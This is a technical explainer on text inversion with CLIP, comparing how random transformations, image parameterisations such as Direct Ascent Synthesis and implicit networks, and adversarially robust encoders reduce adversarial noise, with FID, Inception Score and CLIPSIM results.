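The program draws μ at random between −1 and 1, and σ between about 0.37 and 2.72, which produces colours that no photo would have. Ghiasi and colleagues conjecture that this helps because natural colours alone can't then produce a high score, so the search has to produce meaningful content.

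In a test of ColorShift on the class "ATM" (a cash machine), images made without it were noisy at a low TV weight and blurry at a high one. Adding ColorShift made the weight hardly matter, and the search worked even with no TV penalty. However, the classifier used in the test had extra training to resist small pixel changes, and such networks give cleaner images to begin with, so an ordinary CLIP model may need more help.

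*Plug-In Inversion* also shifts the image at random, averages over up to 32 recoloured copies, and builds the image outwards from a small patch in the centre. In the paper's tests, more copies helped only slightly, and one or two were enough for satisfactory images.

For CLIP, Kazemi and colleagues replaced ColorShift with milder colour changes, added rotation, rescaling and noise, and brought back the penalties that *Plug-In Inversion* was designed to avoid. *On mitigating stability-plasticity dilemma in CLIP-guided image morphing via geodesic distillation loss* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also adapts *Plug-In Inversion* to CLIP, using random changes of perspective among other transformations, but it starts from an existing picture and alters it to fit a text.

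### The recipe step by step

The procedure of Kazemi and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Encode the phrase, and fill an image of 64 by 64 pixels with random noise.
2. Make a batch of copies. Rotate each by up to 30 degrees, shift it by up to 10 per cent of its width and height, and rescale it by a factor between 0.7 and 1.2.
3. Change the brightness, contrast and saturation of each copy by up to 40 per cent, and its hue by up to a tenth of the colour circle.
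4. Add Gaussian noise to each copy with a probability of one half.
5. Encode the copies, average their cosine similarities with the phrase and subtract the penalties.
6. Compute the gradient with respect to the original image, and update that image with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.1.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until the total reaches 3,400 updates, enlarging the image to 128 by 128 pixels at update 900 and to 224 by 224 at update 1,800.

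Each copy needs its own random changes. The usual PyTorch functions apply the same change to a whole batch, which would leave the copies identical, so Kazemi and colleagues used the Kornia library instead.

The shifts are large compared with the encoder's patches. Most of the pictures come from a model whose patches are 16 pixels wide, and a 10 per cent shift of the full-size image is 22 pixels. The largest rotation moves the midpoint of each edge by 58 pixels. A pattern that depends on lining up with the patches will therefore rarely do so.

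Adam also keeps a running average of recent gradients for each pixel value and divides it by their typical size. If a value's gradient keeps changing sign from one batch of copies to the next, the average stays near zero and the value barely moves. When the sign stays the same, the value moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, however small the gradient is. A weak but consistent gradient can therefore change the image more than a strong one that keeps reversing.

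Gradually increasing the resolution also helps. At 64 by 64 pixels, the image has only 12,288 numbers, so it cannot contain the finest grain while the main shapes are forming.

### How much the transformations contribute

The clearest measurement comes from Ganz and Elad, who used CLIPDraw, the tool that builds pictures from brush strokes, to make drawings for 100 phrases with and without random transformations. They then used two other CLIP-type models to match each drawing to one of the 100 phrases. Without transformations, the two models matched 2 per cent and 1 per cent of the drawings correctly, compared with 1 per cent expected from guessing. With transformations, they matched 31 and 70 per cent correctly.

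This result is striking because drawing with strokes already rules out pixel-level grain. Apparently a search can still arrange strokes into an adversarial pattern, so restricting fine detail isn't enough. The two models that judged the drawings belong to the same family as the model that guided them and may share some of its weaknesses. But shared weaknesses would tend to help the drawings made without transformations as well, and the judges still couldn't match those to their phrases.

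When optimising pixels, Croce and colleagues also tried using 32 altered copies of the image, following a procedure by Ganz and Elad that uses no TV penalty. Ordinary CLIP models had previously given them mainly noise, but now produced images that people could interpret. The two experiments also used different optimisers and numbers of steps, so the transformations may not account for all the improvement. Some fine-grained noise remained, though much less with encoders trained to resist small pixel changes.

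### What the transformations add to the picture

With random shifts, the optimisation does little to favour any particular position for an object. Ghiasi and colleagues found that most of the meaningful content scattered towards the edges unless they built the image outwards from the centre. They attribute this to the networks' insensitivity to position.

The objective also has no term for the number of objects in the image. For "a bowl of soup", four small bowls might score as well as one large bowl, or even better, because a random shift that cuts off one bowl leaves the other three intact. If an optimised image shows several dogs for the phrase "a dog", the repetition could come from the transformations, so it is weak evidence that the model associates the word with groups of dogs.

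Colours also need caution, because if an image has to score well under many colour changes, its exact colours matter less to the search and can end up far from natural. Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't produce natural colours. When they used its output as the starting point for DeepInversion, an older method that relies on penalties, the colours and textures improved while the objects stayed largely the same. The encoder also affects colour. Ganz and Elad ran the same procedure on several encoders that they had trained to resist small pixel changes, and the ConvNeXt encoder, which uses a different design from vision transformers, gave much more saturated colours. A bright orange sky could therefore come from the phrase, the colour changes or the type of encoder.

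A transformation that improves images optimised with one model can make them worse with another. Barbano and colleagues optimised images from descriptions of unfamiliar objects, such as a moongate (a circular opening in a garden wall), then used them to teach the models these objects. With CLIP, they rotated, shifted and rescaled the image at random. With ViLT, which processes image and text together in a single network, the same transformations produced noisy images, so the researchers turned them off.

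Perhaps ViLT's score changes more when an image is rotated or shifted. The gradients from different versions would then point in different directions, and combining them would produce noise instead of removing it. But Barbano and colleagues also had to use a different objective, because ViLT predicts whether an image and a text match without comparing two separate embeddings. The architecture may not be the only reason. Either way, a set of transformations that works for CLIP is a poor default for another kind of model, and a noisy result doesn't show that the model has learned nothing about the phrase.

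### Does the average describe the final image?

Croce and colleagues object that this kind of search doesn't visualise the score people use in practice. CLIP normally encodes an image once, but the search combines the embeddings of many altered copies, and the result differs from the embedding of the final image. They direct the objection at Ganz and Elad, but it also applies to Kazemi and colleagues, whose method changes the position and colour of every copy and so almost never scores the unaltered image it returns.

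The mathematics supports part of this objection. Let uᵢ be the embedding of copy i and t the embedding of the phrase, both scaled to length 1, and let ū be the average of all the uᵢ. The average cosine is then

(1/b) Σᵢ (uᵢ · t) = ū · t

The score therefore depends on the copies only through their average embedding ū, which may not be the embedding of any image. How misleading this is depends on whether the program averages the cosines or takes the cosine of the average embedding.

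Suppose the phrase has the embedding (1, 0) and two copies have the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Each copy has a cosine of 0.6 with the phrase, so the average cosine is also 0.6. The average embedding is (0.6, 0), which points in the same direction as the phrase's embedding and so has a cosine of 1 with it. Averaging the embeddings first would therefore give a perfect score even though neither copy matches the phrase that well. Averaging the cosines, as in the objective at the start of this section, avoids this error because the average can't be higher than the best copy's score.

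The final image can still score badly even if its altered copies score well. To check, one can encode the unaltered image once and compare its score with the copies' average. A large gap would be surprising, because the unaltered image lies near the middle of the range of rotations, sizes and colours that the copies cover. If the scores are close, CLIP also associates the unaltered image with the phrase.

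The check can't show that CLIP scores this image highest. The noise from the plain loop, which the transformations are meant to exclude, may well score higher. Croce and colleagues are right that this changes the question. But people also use CLIP on photos taken from different distances, at different angles and in different light, so an image that scores well under all these conditions is arguably more relevant to CLIP's everyday behaviour than a pattern that scores well at only one position.

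Ganz and Elad (2024) later criticised their own method on other grounds, arguing in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* that if a search needs many altered copies, the gradient from a single copy must contain too little information to produce a realistic image. This is plausible, but averaging can only bring out a signal that the individual gradients already contain, so the need for it suggests that the signal is weak rather than missing. They then trained the image encoder further, after which 50 steps without a batch of altered copies were enough to produce realistic images. However, this training changes the weights, whereas averaging over transformations leaves the original model unchanged.

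## Building the image from coarse to fine

Random transformations and penalties change the score that the search maximises. Another remedy leaves the score unchanged and changes the parameterisation, which is the set of numbers that the program adjusts and computes the image from. In the plain loop, these numbers are the pixel values. They could instead be the strengths of waves, the pixels of several layers or the weights of a small neural network, as long as the program can compute how each number affects each pixel.

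### Why the choice of numbers matters

The parameterisation affects the result even though CLIP gives a picture the same score however the program stores it. The search starts from noise or plain grey and takes small steps that raise the score, rather than comparing all possible pictures. The parameterisation determines the direction of each step.

Let G be a table of the rates at which each pixel value changes with each stored number. A gradient step of size η on the stored numbers changes the pixels by about

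Δx = η G Gᵀ ∇ₓs

In the plain loop, G has no effect, and each pixel value moves in proportion to its own gradient. With other parameterisations, the gradient at one pixel also moves other pixels. The score still rises, by about η|Gᵀ∇ₓs|², which can't be negative. Many directions therefore raise the score, and they can produce different pictures.

A toy problem from *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) shows that the way a program stores its variables can change where optimisation ends. Two numbers, x and y, should each minimise (z² − 1)², which is lowest at z = 1 and z = −1. If they start at x = 0.1 and y = −0.3, small gradient steps take x to 1 and y to −1. If the program instead stores three numbers a, b and c, and computes x = a + c and y = b + c, then x and y both end at −1 from the same start. The slope is steeper at y, so y has more influence on the shared c, and the change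 in c moves x across zero.

The possible solutions are the same as before, but the set of starting points that lead to each one, called its basin of attraction, has changed. Pixels that share stored numbers tend to become brighter or darker together, which favours broad shapes over grain.

### Waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves that run across it at various angles. Some are as wide as the picture and others alternate from one pixel to the next. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues adjusted the strengths of these waves, z, and computed the image from them:

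x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

The operation ⊙ multiplies each wave's strength by a fixed weight from the list w, and the inverse Fourier transform F⁻¹ then adds up the waves. Broad waves have larger weights because they carry most of the contrast in photos.

The weight scales both the gradient for z and the effect of z on the picture. If a broad wave has ten times the weight of a fine one, plain gradient ascent therefore moves it 100 times as far for the same slope in the image. The Adam optimiser, which Olah and colleagues used, evens out the gradients and reduces this ratio to about ten. They treated colour similarly. Because red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photos, the program adjusted mixtures of them that vary independently.

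Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their waves only speed up the search or also change where it ends. Results kept improving even in very long runs, so the search had apparently not finished. But the waves reduced fine noise even with every other remedy switched off. If they only speed up the search, a long enough search over pixels would produce the same picture. Practical searches stop long before that, so the picture depends on the parameterisation either way.

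The approach is still in use, for example in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), but it works less well on newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) used it to visualise all 1000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer. The resulting images had far more energy at high spatial frequencies than photos do.

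Their own method, MACO, takes away the choice of how strong each wave is. A wave has a magnitude, which is its height, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO fixes every magnitude r at its average over the ImageNet photos and adjusts only the phases φ:

x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})

Fel and colleagues chose this split because people recognise objects mainly by phase. It also halves the number of values to optimise.

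Weighting the magnitudes leaves every picture possible, but MACO fixes them, so all its pictures have the same amount of contrast at each wave width. A picture of fog must therefore contain as much fine detail as a picture of gravel. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some features, including spurious ones, may only show up in images that depart from the natural spectrum. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which alters existing photos to strengthen a feature, found MACO's pictures slightly noisier and lower in contrast than those made with ordinary waves, and attributed this to too much constraint.

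MACO pictures helped people predict how a classifier would respond. Fel and colleagues showed 174 participants two copies of a photo, each with a different part covered, and asked which copy would activate a given output more strongly. Participants who had seen MACO pictures of that output did significantly better than those who had seen pictures made with weighted waves. The weighted-wave group did not do significantly better than participants who had seen no pictures.

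### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker brought the preference for broad shapes to CLIP in a simpler form. Their method, Direct Ascent Synthesis, stores the image as a stack of layers, ranging from a single pixel to the full 224 by 224. The program enlarges every layer to full size, adds them together and squashes the sum into the permitted range:

x = ½ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ resize₂₂₄(Pᵣ) )

Pᵣ is the layer of r by r pixels. The smallest layer sets the overall colour, the 8 by 8 layer can place a bright patch in one corner, and only the largest can change one pixel independently of its neighbours. With a layer at every size from 1 to 224, the program adjusts about 11.3 million numbers to produce 150,528 pixel values.

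A row of four pixels shows why all these extra numbers make the picture smoother. Let the layers have 4, 2 and 1 pixels, let the program enlarge them by repeating values, and leave out the squashing. Suppose the pixel gradient is (0.3, 0.1, 0.2, −0.2). A number in a smaller layer feeds several pixels, so its gradient is the sum of theirs. With a step size of 1, the layers change as follows:

| Layer | Gradient for its numbers | Resulting change in the four pixels |
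|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | (0.3, 0.1, 0.2, −0.2) | (0.3, 0.1, 0.2, −0.2) |
| 2 pixels | (0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0) |
| 1 pixel | (0.4) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) |
| All layers together | | (1.1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2) |

The last pixel becomes brighter even though its own gradient is negative, because the gradients of the other pixels outweigh it. But an alternating gradient such as (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2) adds up to zero in both smaller layers, so the total change equals the gradient.

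This small stack multiplies an even brightening of all four pixels by 7, a contrast between the left and right halves by 3, and a contrast within either pair by 1. The factors are much larger for a real image. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, the layer with only one pixel alone multiplies an even brightening by 50,176.

The largest layer can hold any pixel pattern, so the adversarial patterns from the plain loop are still possible, but they grow much more slowly than broad shapes. The number of steps may therefore matter, and Fort and Whitaker stop after only 100. They say they have no complete theory of why the layers prevent adversarial patterns so effectively.

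At each step, Fort and Whitaker make 32 copies of the image, shift each by up to 56 pixels horizontally and vertically, and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The stored image is 336 pixels wide, so a shifted copy never has an empty border. The final picture is the middle 224 by 224 pixels. They say that neither the layers nor these transformations are enough on their own.

Fort and Whitaker also average the gradients from three encoders, one from OpenAI and two OpenCLIP models of the same design trained on different data. A pattern that exploits a defect in one model's weights should have little effect on the other two. They consider the improvement marginal and say that one encoder is enough, although some CLIP models gave particularly bad pictures for no reason they could find.

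Three stages of the method were compared using example pictures, without measurements. Optimising pixels directly gave an adversarial pattern. Adding the transformations and the extra encoders produced some structure but no coherent scene, and adding the layers produced a natural-looking picture. Layers are not the only way to get a recognisable image, since Croce and colleagues obtained them from ordinary CLIP models by optimising pixels with 32 altered copies. The method of Kazemi and colleagues also works from coarse to fine, starting with a small image and enlarging it twice, but it adjusts only one size at a time.

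Fort and Whitaker point out that the power in their images falls with the square of the spatial frequency, as it does in photos. This is weak evidence about CLIP, because building an image from coarse and fine layers favours broad patterns whatever the phrase.

Many of their published pictures also match more than the phrase in the caption. The method can combine several phrases pᵢ with weights cᵢ:

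maximise Σᵢ cᵢ cos(V(x), T(pᵢ))

One set of pictures used the additional prompt "octane render, unreal engine, ray tracing, volumetric lighting" with a weight of 0.3. It also used two prompts with a weight of −0.3: "multiple exposure", to prevent overlapping images, and "Optical Character Recognition", to discourage lettering. These additions make the pictures more attractive, but if a castle appears in dramatic light, the light may come from the added words. A study of what CLIP associates with "castle" therefore also needs a run without them.

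The image layers work with other kinds of model too. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, applied them to Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images. They optimised images to match the model's internal representation of a word, using 600 steps and image layers from 8 to 448 pixels wide. They gave the centre more weight to keep objects from scattering across the picture. They showed the results to GPT-5, which was not used in the optimisation. GPT-5 named the right animal about half the time when told that the picture showed an animal, even for images optimised to match the representation in Gemma's first layer.

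Wybitul and colleagues warn that many of the pictures GPT-5 recognised would not be easy for people to recognise. They also suspect that the method is sometimes too restrictive and misses associations that don't take a form it favours. So a failed picture is poor evidence that a model lacks an association.

### An image stored as a small network

*Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D'Orazio, Briglia et al., 2026) stores the image as the weights of a small neural network. The network takes a pixel's position, (i, j), and outputs its red, green and blue values, so running it at every position produces the picture. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* had already used such networks to visualise classifiers, and the results looked like paintings made of light.

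The network has five hidden layers of 256 units, or about 265,000 weights, which is more than the number of pixel values. It still constrains the image because changing one weight can alter the whole picture, which makes it hard for the program to adjust a single pixel.

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum u of its inputs and outputs

sin(25 · (|u| + 1) · u)

The output oscillates faster as u moves away from zero, so the network can represent both smooth areas and fine texture. D'Orazio and colleagues set the starting weights so that early layers mostly handle broad waves and later layers mostly handle fine ones. During the search, they give one layer the highest learning rate and its neighbours lower ones, and gradually move this peak from the early layers to the later ones. Colours appear first, then shapes, and finally texture.

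The full method also uses a collection of captioned pictures from the web, LAION Aesthetics:

1. Find the caption whose embedding is closest to that of the phrase, and take its picture.
2. Blur that picture heavily and train the small network to reproduce it. During training, repeatedly change the weights in the most damaging way, by up to 1 per cent of their overall size, so that later small changes won't ruin the picture.
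3. Rotate the embedding of the phrase towards the region where image embeddings lie, and use the result as the target.
4. Find the pictures in the collection that best match the phrase and average their embeddings, giving the best matches the most weight.
5. For 400 steps, render the image, make 32 altered copies, average their embeddings and adjust the network's weights. The loss rewards closeness to the target from step 3 and, with half the weight, to the average from step 4.

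D'Orazio and colleagues also add phrases that describe the desired look of the image, much as Fort and Whitaker do. Step 5 averages the embeddings before computing the cosine, so the score can be high even when no single copy matches the target well, as in the earlier example with two copies.

### Measuring realism and match

D'Orazio and colleagues used three measures to compare several methods on 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photos with human-written captions.

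The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it. A classifier called Inception turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers, and the program computes the mean μ and the covariance Σ of these lists for each set. Then

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^{1/2} )

where Tr means adding up the diagonal entries. If Inception produced only one number per image, this would be (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. FID is therefore zero when the two sets have the same average and the same spread, and lower is better.

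The Inception Score uses the same classifier but no real images. With p(y|x) as the probability that the classifier gives label y to image x, and p(y) as the average of these probabilities over all images, it is

IS = exp( average over x of Σ_y p(y|x) log( p(y|x) / p(y) ) )

It is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the labels vary from image to image. Neither score measures how well an image fits its caption. The third, CLIPSIM, does this with the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the image and the caption, multiplied by 100.

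| Method | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) | CLIPSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, with transformations and penalties | 140.1 | 4.8 | 61.4 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, one encoder | 161.8 | 5.7 | 22.7 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, three encoders | 121.6 | 8.4 | 36.9 |
| Network weights, full method | 72.5 | 9.5 | 38.6 |

The first row is Kazemi and colleagues' method, and the last is D'Orazio and colleagues'. None of these methods changes CLIP's weights or uses a trained image generator. GLIDE, a generator with about 6 billion parameters, has an FID of 12.2 in the same comparison, so even the best of the four methods produces images that are far from realistic.

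With one encoder, Direct Ascent Synthesis has a worse FID than the pixel search, so using layers doesn't guarantee more realistic images than heavier transformations and penalties. Adding the two extra encoders lowers its FID by 40 points, which is hard to reconcile with Fort and Whitaker's view that extra encoders help only marginally. The winning method's developers reported these figures, and they may have tuned their own settings more carefully than those for the other methods.

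Small differences in FID mean little. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) showed that both FID and the Inception Score are biased when computed from a limited number of images, and that the bias differs between models, so using the same number of images for every method doesn't solve the problem. A gap as large as the one between 161.8 and 72.5 is more convincing, especially since the Inception Score also improves.

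### Why the highest score goes with poor realism

The pixel search has by far the highest CLIPSIM, 61.4, but also the lowest Inception Score and a poor FID. A CLIPSIM of 61.4 is a cosine similarity of about 0.61, well above what ordinary photos reach. *CLIPScore* (2021), which proposed using CLIP to grade captions, multiplies the cosine by 2.5 so that the scores of real images and captions spread over roughly 0 to 1. This implies that their cosines rarely go much above 0.4. The noise images that Freiberger and colleagues made for artwork titles also scored well above 0.4.

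CLIPSIM measures almost the same thing that the search maximises, so a very high score shows that the search succeeded. It also suggests the image contains patterns that real photos don't. D'Orazio and colleagues attribute their CLIPSIM score of 61.4 to overfitting to the target embedding.

Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off in a classifier. When they removed the random crops and noise from MACO, the class score rose from 5.05 to 11.7 while FID worsened from 208.1 to 324.5. The magnitudes were fixed, so even a search that can't add extra fine waves can raise the score while making the images less realistic.

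An image that matches the phrase poorly isn't necessarily realistic, though. Direct Ascent Synthesis with one encoder has both the lowest CLIPSIM and the worst FID in the table.

Because the search accepts a lower match score to make the picture look natural, a realistic optimised image shows a fairly natural scene that CLIP matches with the phrase, but not the image that CLIP matches best. It can suggest what kind of scene CLIP associates with the phrase, but it is a poor basis for listing everything that raises the score.

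### What each part of the method contributes

D'Orazio and colleagues also removed parts of their method and measured the effect on 1,000 MS-COCO captions. The full method has a FID of 107.1 in this test. FID is usually higher with fewer images, so the test's figures can be compared with each other but not with those in the main table. The paper elsewhere gives 107.1 as the FID after 40 steps instead of 400, so this test may also have used fewer steps.

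| Version, on 1,000 captions | FID | CLIPSIM | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 107.1 | 38.8 | 7.7 |
| Without the layer-by-layer schedule | 185.1 | 30.5 | 7.8 |
| Without weight changes in training the start | 121.0 | 43.0 | 7.3 |
| Without rotating the text embedding | 111.3 | 46.4 | 9.1 |
| Without the pull towards real-image embeddings | 119.7 | 49.5 | 7.9 |

In the paper's table, the last two versions also lack the layer-by-layer schedule, but in its text they lack only the part named here. The text is more plausible, because removing the schedule alone raises FID to 185.1, and removing a second part would be unlikely to lower it.

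The coarse-to-fine schedule matters most. Without it, all layers change at once and fine texture appears before the layout has settled, which leaves stripes in the picture. This comparison is the clearest evidence that working from coarse to fine improves realism, because a network still represents the image and only the order of the changes differs. The schedule also improves the match with the caption.

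Removing any of the other three parts raises CLIPSIM and worsens FID, as expected from the trade-off. For example, without the pull towards real-image embeddings, colours become harsher and small objects are duplicated.

### Content from the retrieved pictures

The retrieved pictures make the results harder to interpret. Suppose the phrase is "a bowl of soup" and most of the retrieved pictures also show bread. Their average embedding will then reflect the bread, and the search may add a loaf even if the phrase alone would not have produced one. CLIP selected the pictures, so the loaf depends partly on the model, but it may reflect how people photograph soup more than what CLIP associates with the phrase.

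The starting picture can also affect the result. D'Orazio and colleagues took starting pictures made for a lake, a dog in sunglasses and a city with neon lights, and optimised each one for four unrelated phrases, such as oranges in a bowl and a monastery on a cliff. The results still showed the right subjects, but the starting picture affected where objects appeared and, more strongly, the colours. The neon city also left more visible artefacts. The layout and colours of these pictures are therefore weak evidence of what the model associates with the phrase. The test changed only the starting picture, so it doesn't show how much content comes from the pull towards real-image embeddings.

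D'Orazio and colleagues argue that their benchmark is a strict test because MS-COCO differs greatly from the collection they retrieve from. They compared CLIP embeddings of 30,000 images from each and found that the distance between the two collections is about 100 times that between two halves of the same one. But two collections can differ overall and still both contain many images of soup with bread, so this doesn't rule out borrowed content.

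A simpler version of the method avoids the problem. It starts from random network weights and leaves out the rotation and the pull towards real-image embeddings. On the 10,000 captions of the main comparison, its results were:

| Version, on 10,000 captions | FID | CLIPSIM | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without retrieved pictures | 92.7 | 46.9 | 9.5 |
| Full method | 72.5 | 38.6 | 9.5 |

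The simpler version, with one encoder, still has a much better FID than Direct Ascent Synthesis with three (121.6). Much of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on retrieved pictures. D'Orazio and colleagues say that starting from retrieved pictures merely speeds up the search, but the comparison can't confirm this because the simpler version lacks three parts at once.

The simpler version is better for studying CLIP despite its higher FID, because nothing in its images can have come from another picture. The parameterisation can still affect the content. When D'Orazio and colleagues used their full method to make the monastery picture at 448 by 448 pixels instead of 224 by 224, a second building appeared. The phrase was the same, so the extra building is better explained by the size of the image than by what CLIP associates with monasteries.

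## Encoders trained to resist small pixel changes

All the remedies so far leave CLIP's weights unchanged. Researchers can instead train the image encoder further, until small pixel changes hardly move its embedding, and then run a search much like the plain loop. Adversarial patterns no longer raise the score by much, so the search has to make changes that people can see. However, the pictures then come from the retrained model, not the original CLIP.

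### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the loss L low on training images x with labels y. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it low even after an opponent has made the most damaging change δ to each image, within a permitted set Δ:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The set Δ usually limits either the largest change to any one pixel value or the length of δ as a vector. Each training step deals with the maximum before the minimum:

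1. Take a batch of images and set every δ to zero or to a little noise.
2. Take a few gradient steps on δ that raise the loss, bringing δ back within the limit after each one.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the changed images.

Step 2 resembles the text inversion loop, except that it starts from a photo and can change it only slightly. Training therefore repeatedly finds adversarial patterns and makes the network less sensitive to them.

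A linear score w · x shows roughly how this training changes the gradient. Suppose pixel i is on average mᵢ brighter than mid-grey in photos of soup and mᵢ darker in other photos. If its weight wᵢ is positive, the pixel contributes wᵢmᵢ on average towards the right answer. An opponent who can move each pixel by ε reduces this to wᵢ(mᵢ − ε). If ε is 4/255 (about 0.016), a pixel with mᵢ = 0.3 keeps 95 per cent of its contribution. A pixel with mᵢ = 0.005 favours the wrong answer, so training pushes its weight towards zero. The gradient of a linear score is the list of weights, so after this training it shows only the pixels where soup differs visibly from other things.

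Researchers disagree about why the effect also occurs in deep networks, which are not linear. *MAGIC* (2022), a paper on generating images with classifiers, cites one explanation that adversarial training makes a network learn more high-level features, and another that it keeps the gradients closer to the set of natural images.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used gradient steps on the pixels to raise an adversarially trained classifier's score for a chosen class, with none of the usual penalties. The resulting images looked like members of that class. On ImageNet, they had a better Inception Score than images from the generator BigGAN (259 against 233) but a much worse FID (36.0 against 7.4). Santurkar and colleagues attribute the high Inception Score to the images being essentially adversarial examples, which also tend to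 make other classifiers confident.

However, they started each search from an image drawn from a normal distribution fitted to photos of the class, rather than from pure noise, so some of the colour and layout came from those photos.

Robust training also doesn't guarantee that a model relies on the object. Santurkar and colleagues warn that a classifier with an easy task may rely on the background, and they report this kind of problem in some robust classifiers trained only to tell horses from zebras. A visible shortcut can show up in the optimised image, which is useful to someone studying the model.

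### Two ways to retrain CLIP

CLIP has no fixed classes, so adversarial training needs another loss. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, supplies classes from ImageNet. It turns each class name into a text such as "A photo of a goldfish" and encodes all 1000 texts. If T_k is the embedding for class k and V the image encoder, the loss for an image x of class y is

max over δ of −log( exp(cos(V(x + δ), T_y)) / Σₖ exp(cos(V(x + δ), T_k)) )

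Training lowers this loss by changing only V. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) object in *Robust CLIP* that the loss involves only those 1000 texts. It does not stop the image embeddings from shifting relative to every other text, and text inversion is interesting mainly for phrases outside such a list.

Their alternative, FARE, uses neither labels nor texts. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, V₀, and trains V so that its embedding of the changed image stays close to the original embedding of the unchanged one:

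max over δ of ‖V(x + δ) − V₀(x)‖²

In the experiments, each attack used ten gradient steps and could change each pixel value by at most 2/255 or 4/255. Two passes through the ImageNet photos were enough, using about 0.2 per cent of the computation needed to train CLIP.

Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that an image's scores change little if its new embedding stays close to the old one. If the two embeddings are a distance d apart, the image's cosine similarity with any text changes by at most 2d/ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the longer embedding. This guarantee is only useful when d is small. If ℓ is 10 and d is 1, the similarity could change by up to 0.2, enough to overturn the right caption's lead of 0.15 in the dog example at the start.

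### Text inversion with robust encoders

Croce and colleagues retrained several OpenCLIP models with both methods, using the larger limit of 4/255. For text inversion, they started from a mid-grey image with added noise of at most 8/255 and took 500 steps to increase the cosine similarity between the image and the phrase. They used no altered copies, smoothness penalty or special parameterisation.

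Where ordinary CLIP had mostly produced noise, the robust encoders produced pictures with clearly recognisable subjects, including famous paintings and public figures.

The search had one restriction, a limit of 100 on the total change, measured as the length of the vector of all pixel changes. Croce and colleagues say this limit acts as a regulariser. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 pixel values, each can move by about 0.26, roughly half the distance from mid-grey to black or white. The limit restricts contrast but doesn't favour broad shapes over fine grain. Ordinary CLIP returned noise under the same limit, so most of the improvement must come from the robust encoder.

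The evidence for these results is mainly a set of example pictures that Croce and colleagues show side by side, and the difference is easy to see. But they don't report how many phrases failed, and nobody asked viewers who hadn't seen the phrases to name the subjects. Someone who knows that a blurred face is supposed to be a particular politician may see a likeness that other viewers wouldn't.

### Training on captions

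Ganz and Elad had retrained CLIP for this purpose earlier, in *CLIPAG*, using web images with their captions instead of ImageNet classes. They altered each image to match its caption less well, then trained the image encoder to match the two again, keeping the text encoder fixed. They set a very small limit on the alterations, equivalent to an average change of about 1/255 per pixel value, because they wanted readable gradients more than strong resistance to attacks and feared that heavier training would erase some of what CLIP had learned.

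Their experiment with CLIPDraw, described earlier for ordinary CLIP, also allows a comparison between robust training and random transformations. The two judging models matched these shares of the drawings to the right phrase:

| Encoder guiding the drawing | Random transformations | Correct, first judge | Correct, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 2% | 1% |
| Robust | No | 19% | 32% |
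| Ordinary | Yes | 31% | 70% |
| Robust | Yes | 52% | 72% |

Robust training helps a great deal when no transformations are used, but transformations without robust training help more. This suggests that retraining is less necessary than the contrast in Croce and colleagues' pictures implies, at least when the limit on pixel changes is this small and the images are drawings made of strokes.

For images made by optimising pixels, Ganz and Elad report an FID of 42.3 on 30,000 MS-COCO captions. Their search used random transformations and started from the low-resolution image, among several candidates, that CLIP matched best with the caption.

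### Training against the search's own output

In 2024, Ganz and Elad added a second training goal. Their model, CLIP-JEM, treats the negative cosine similarity as an energy, so a well-matched image and text have low energy. During training, the program starts from random pixels and runs 50 steps of text inversion on the current encoder. It then trains the encoder to score the resulting images lower than real photos with the same captions. Adversarial training continues at the same time. If inversion finds a new kind of noise that scores highly, the next training steps lower its score.

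Ganz and Elad took images of pure noise and changed each pixel value by at most 2/255 to raise the score. With ordinary CLIP, the average score rose from 0.20 to 0.30, the same as for photos that a good image editor had altered to fit the text. With CLIP-JEM, it rose only from 0.091 to 0.096.

Ganz and Elad also compared the new encoders with a newly trained CLIPAG model on MS-COCO captions, using a ViT-B/32 CLIP model to compute CLIPSIM:

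| Training and encoder | Parameters | Transformations | FID | CLIPSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG, ConvNeXt-L | 200 million | Yes | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| CLIPAG, ConvNeXt-L | 200 million | No | 82.0 | 30.3 |
| CLIP-JEM, ViT-B/32 | 88 million | No | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNeXt-B | 88 million | No | 34.8 | 31.6 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNeXt-L | 200 million | No | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNeXt-XXL | 846 million | No | 23.4 | 33.5 |

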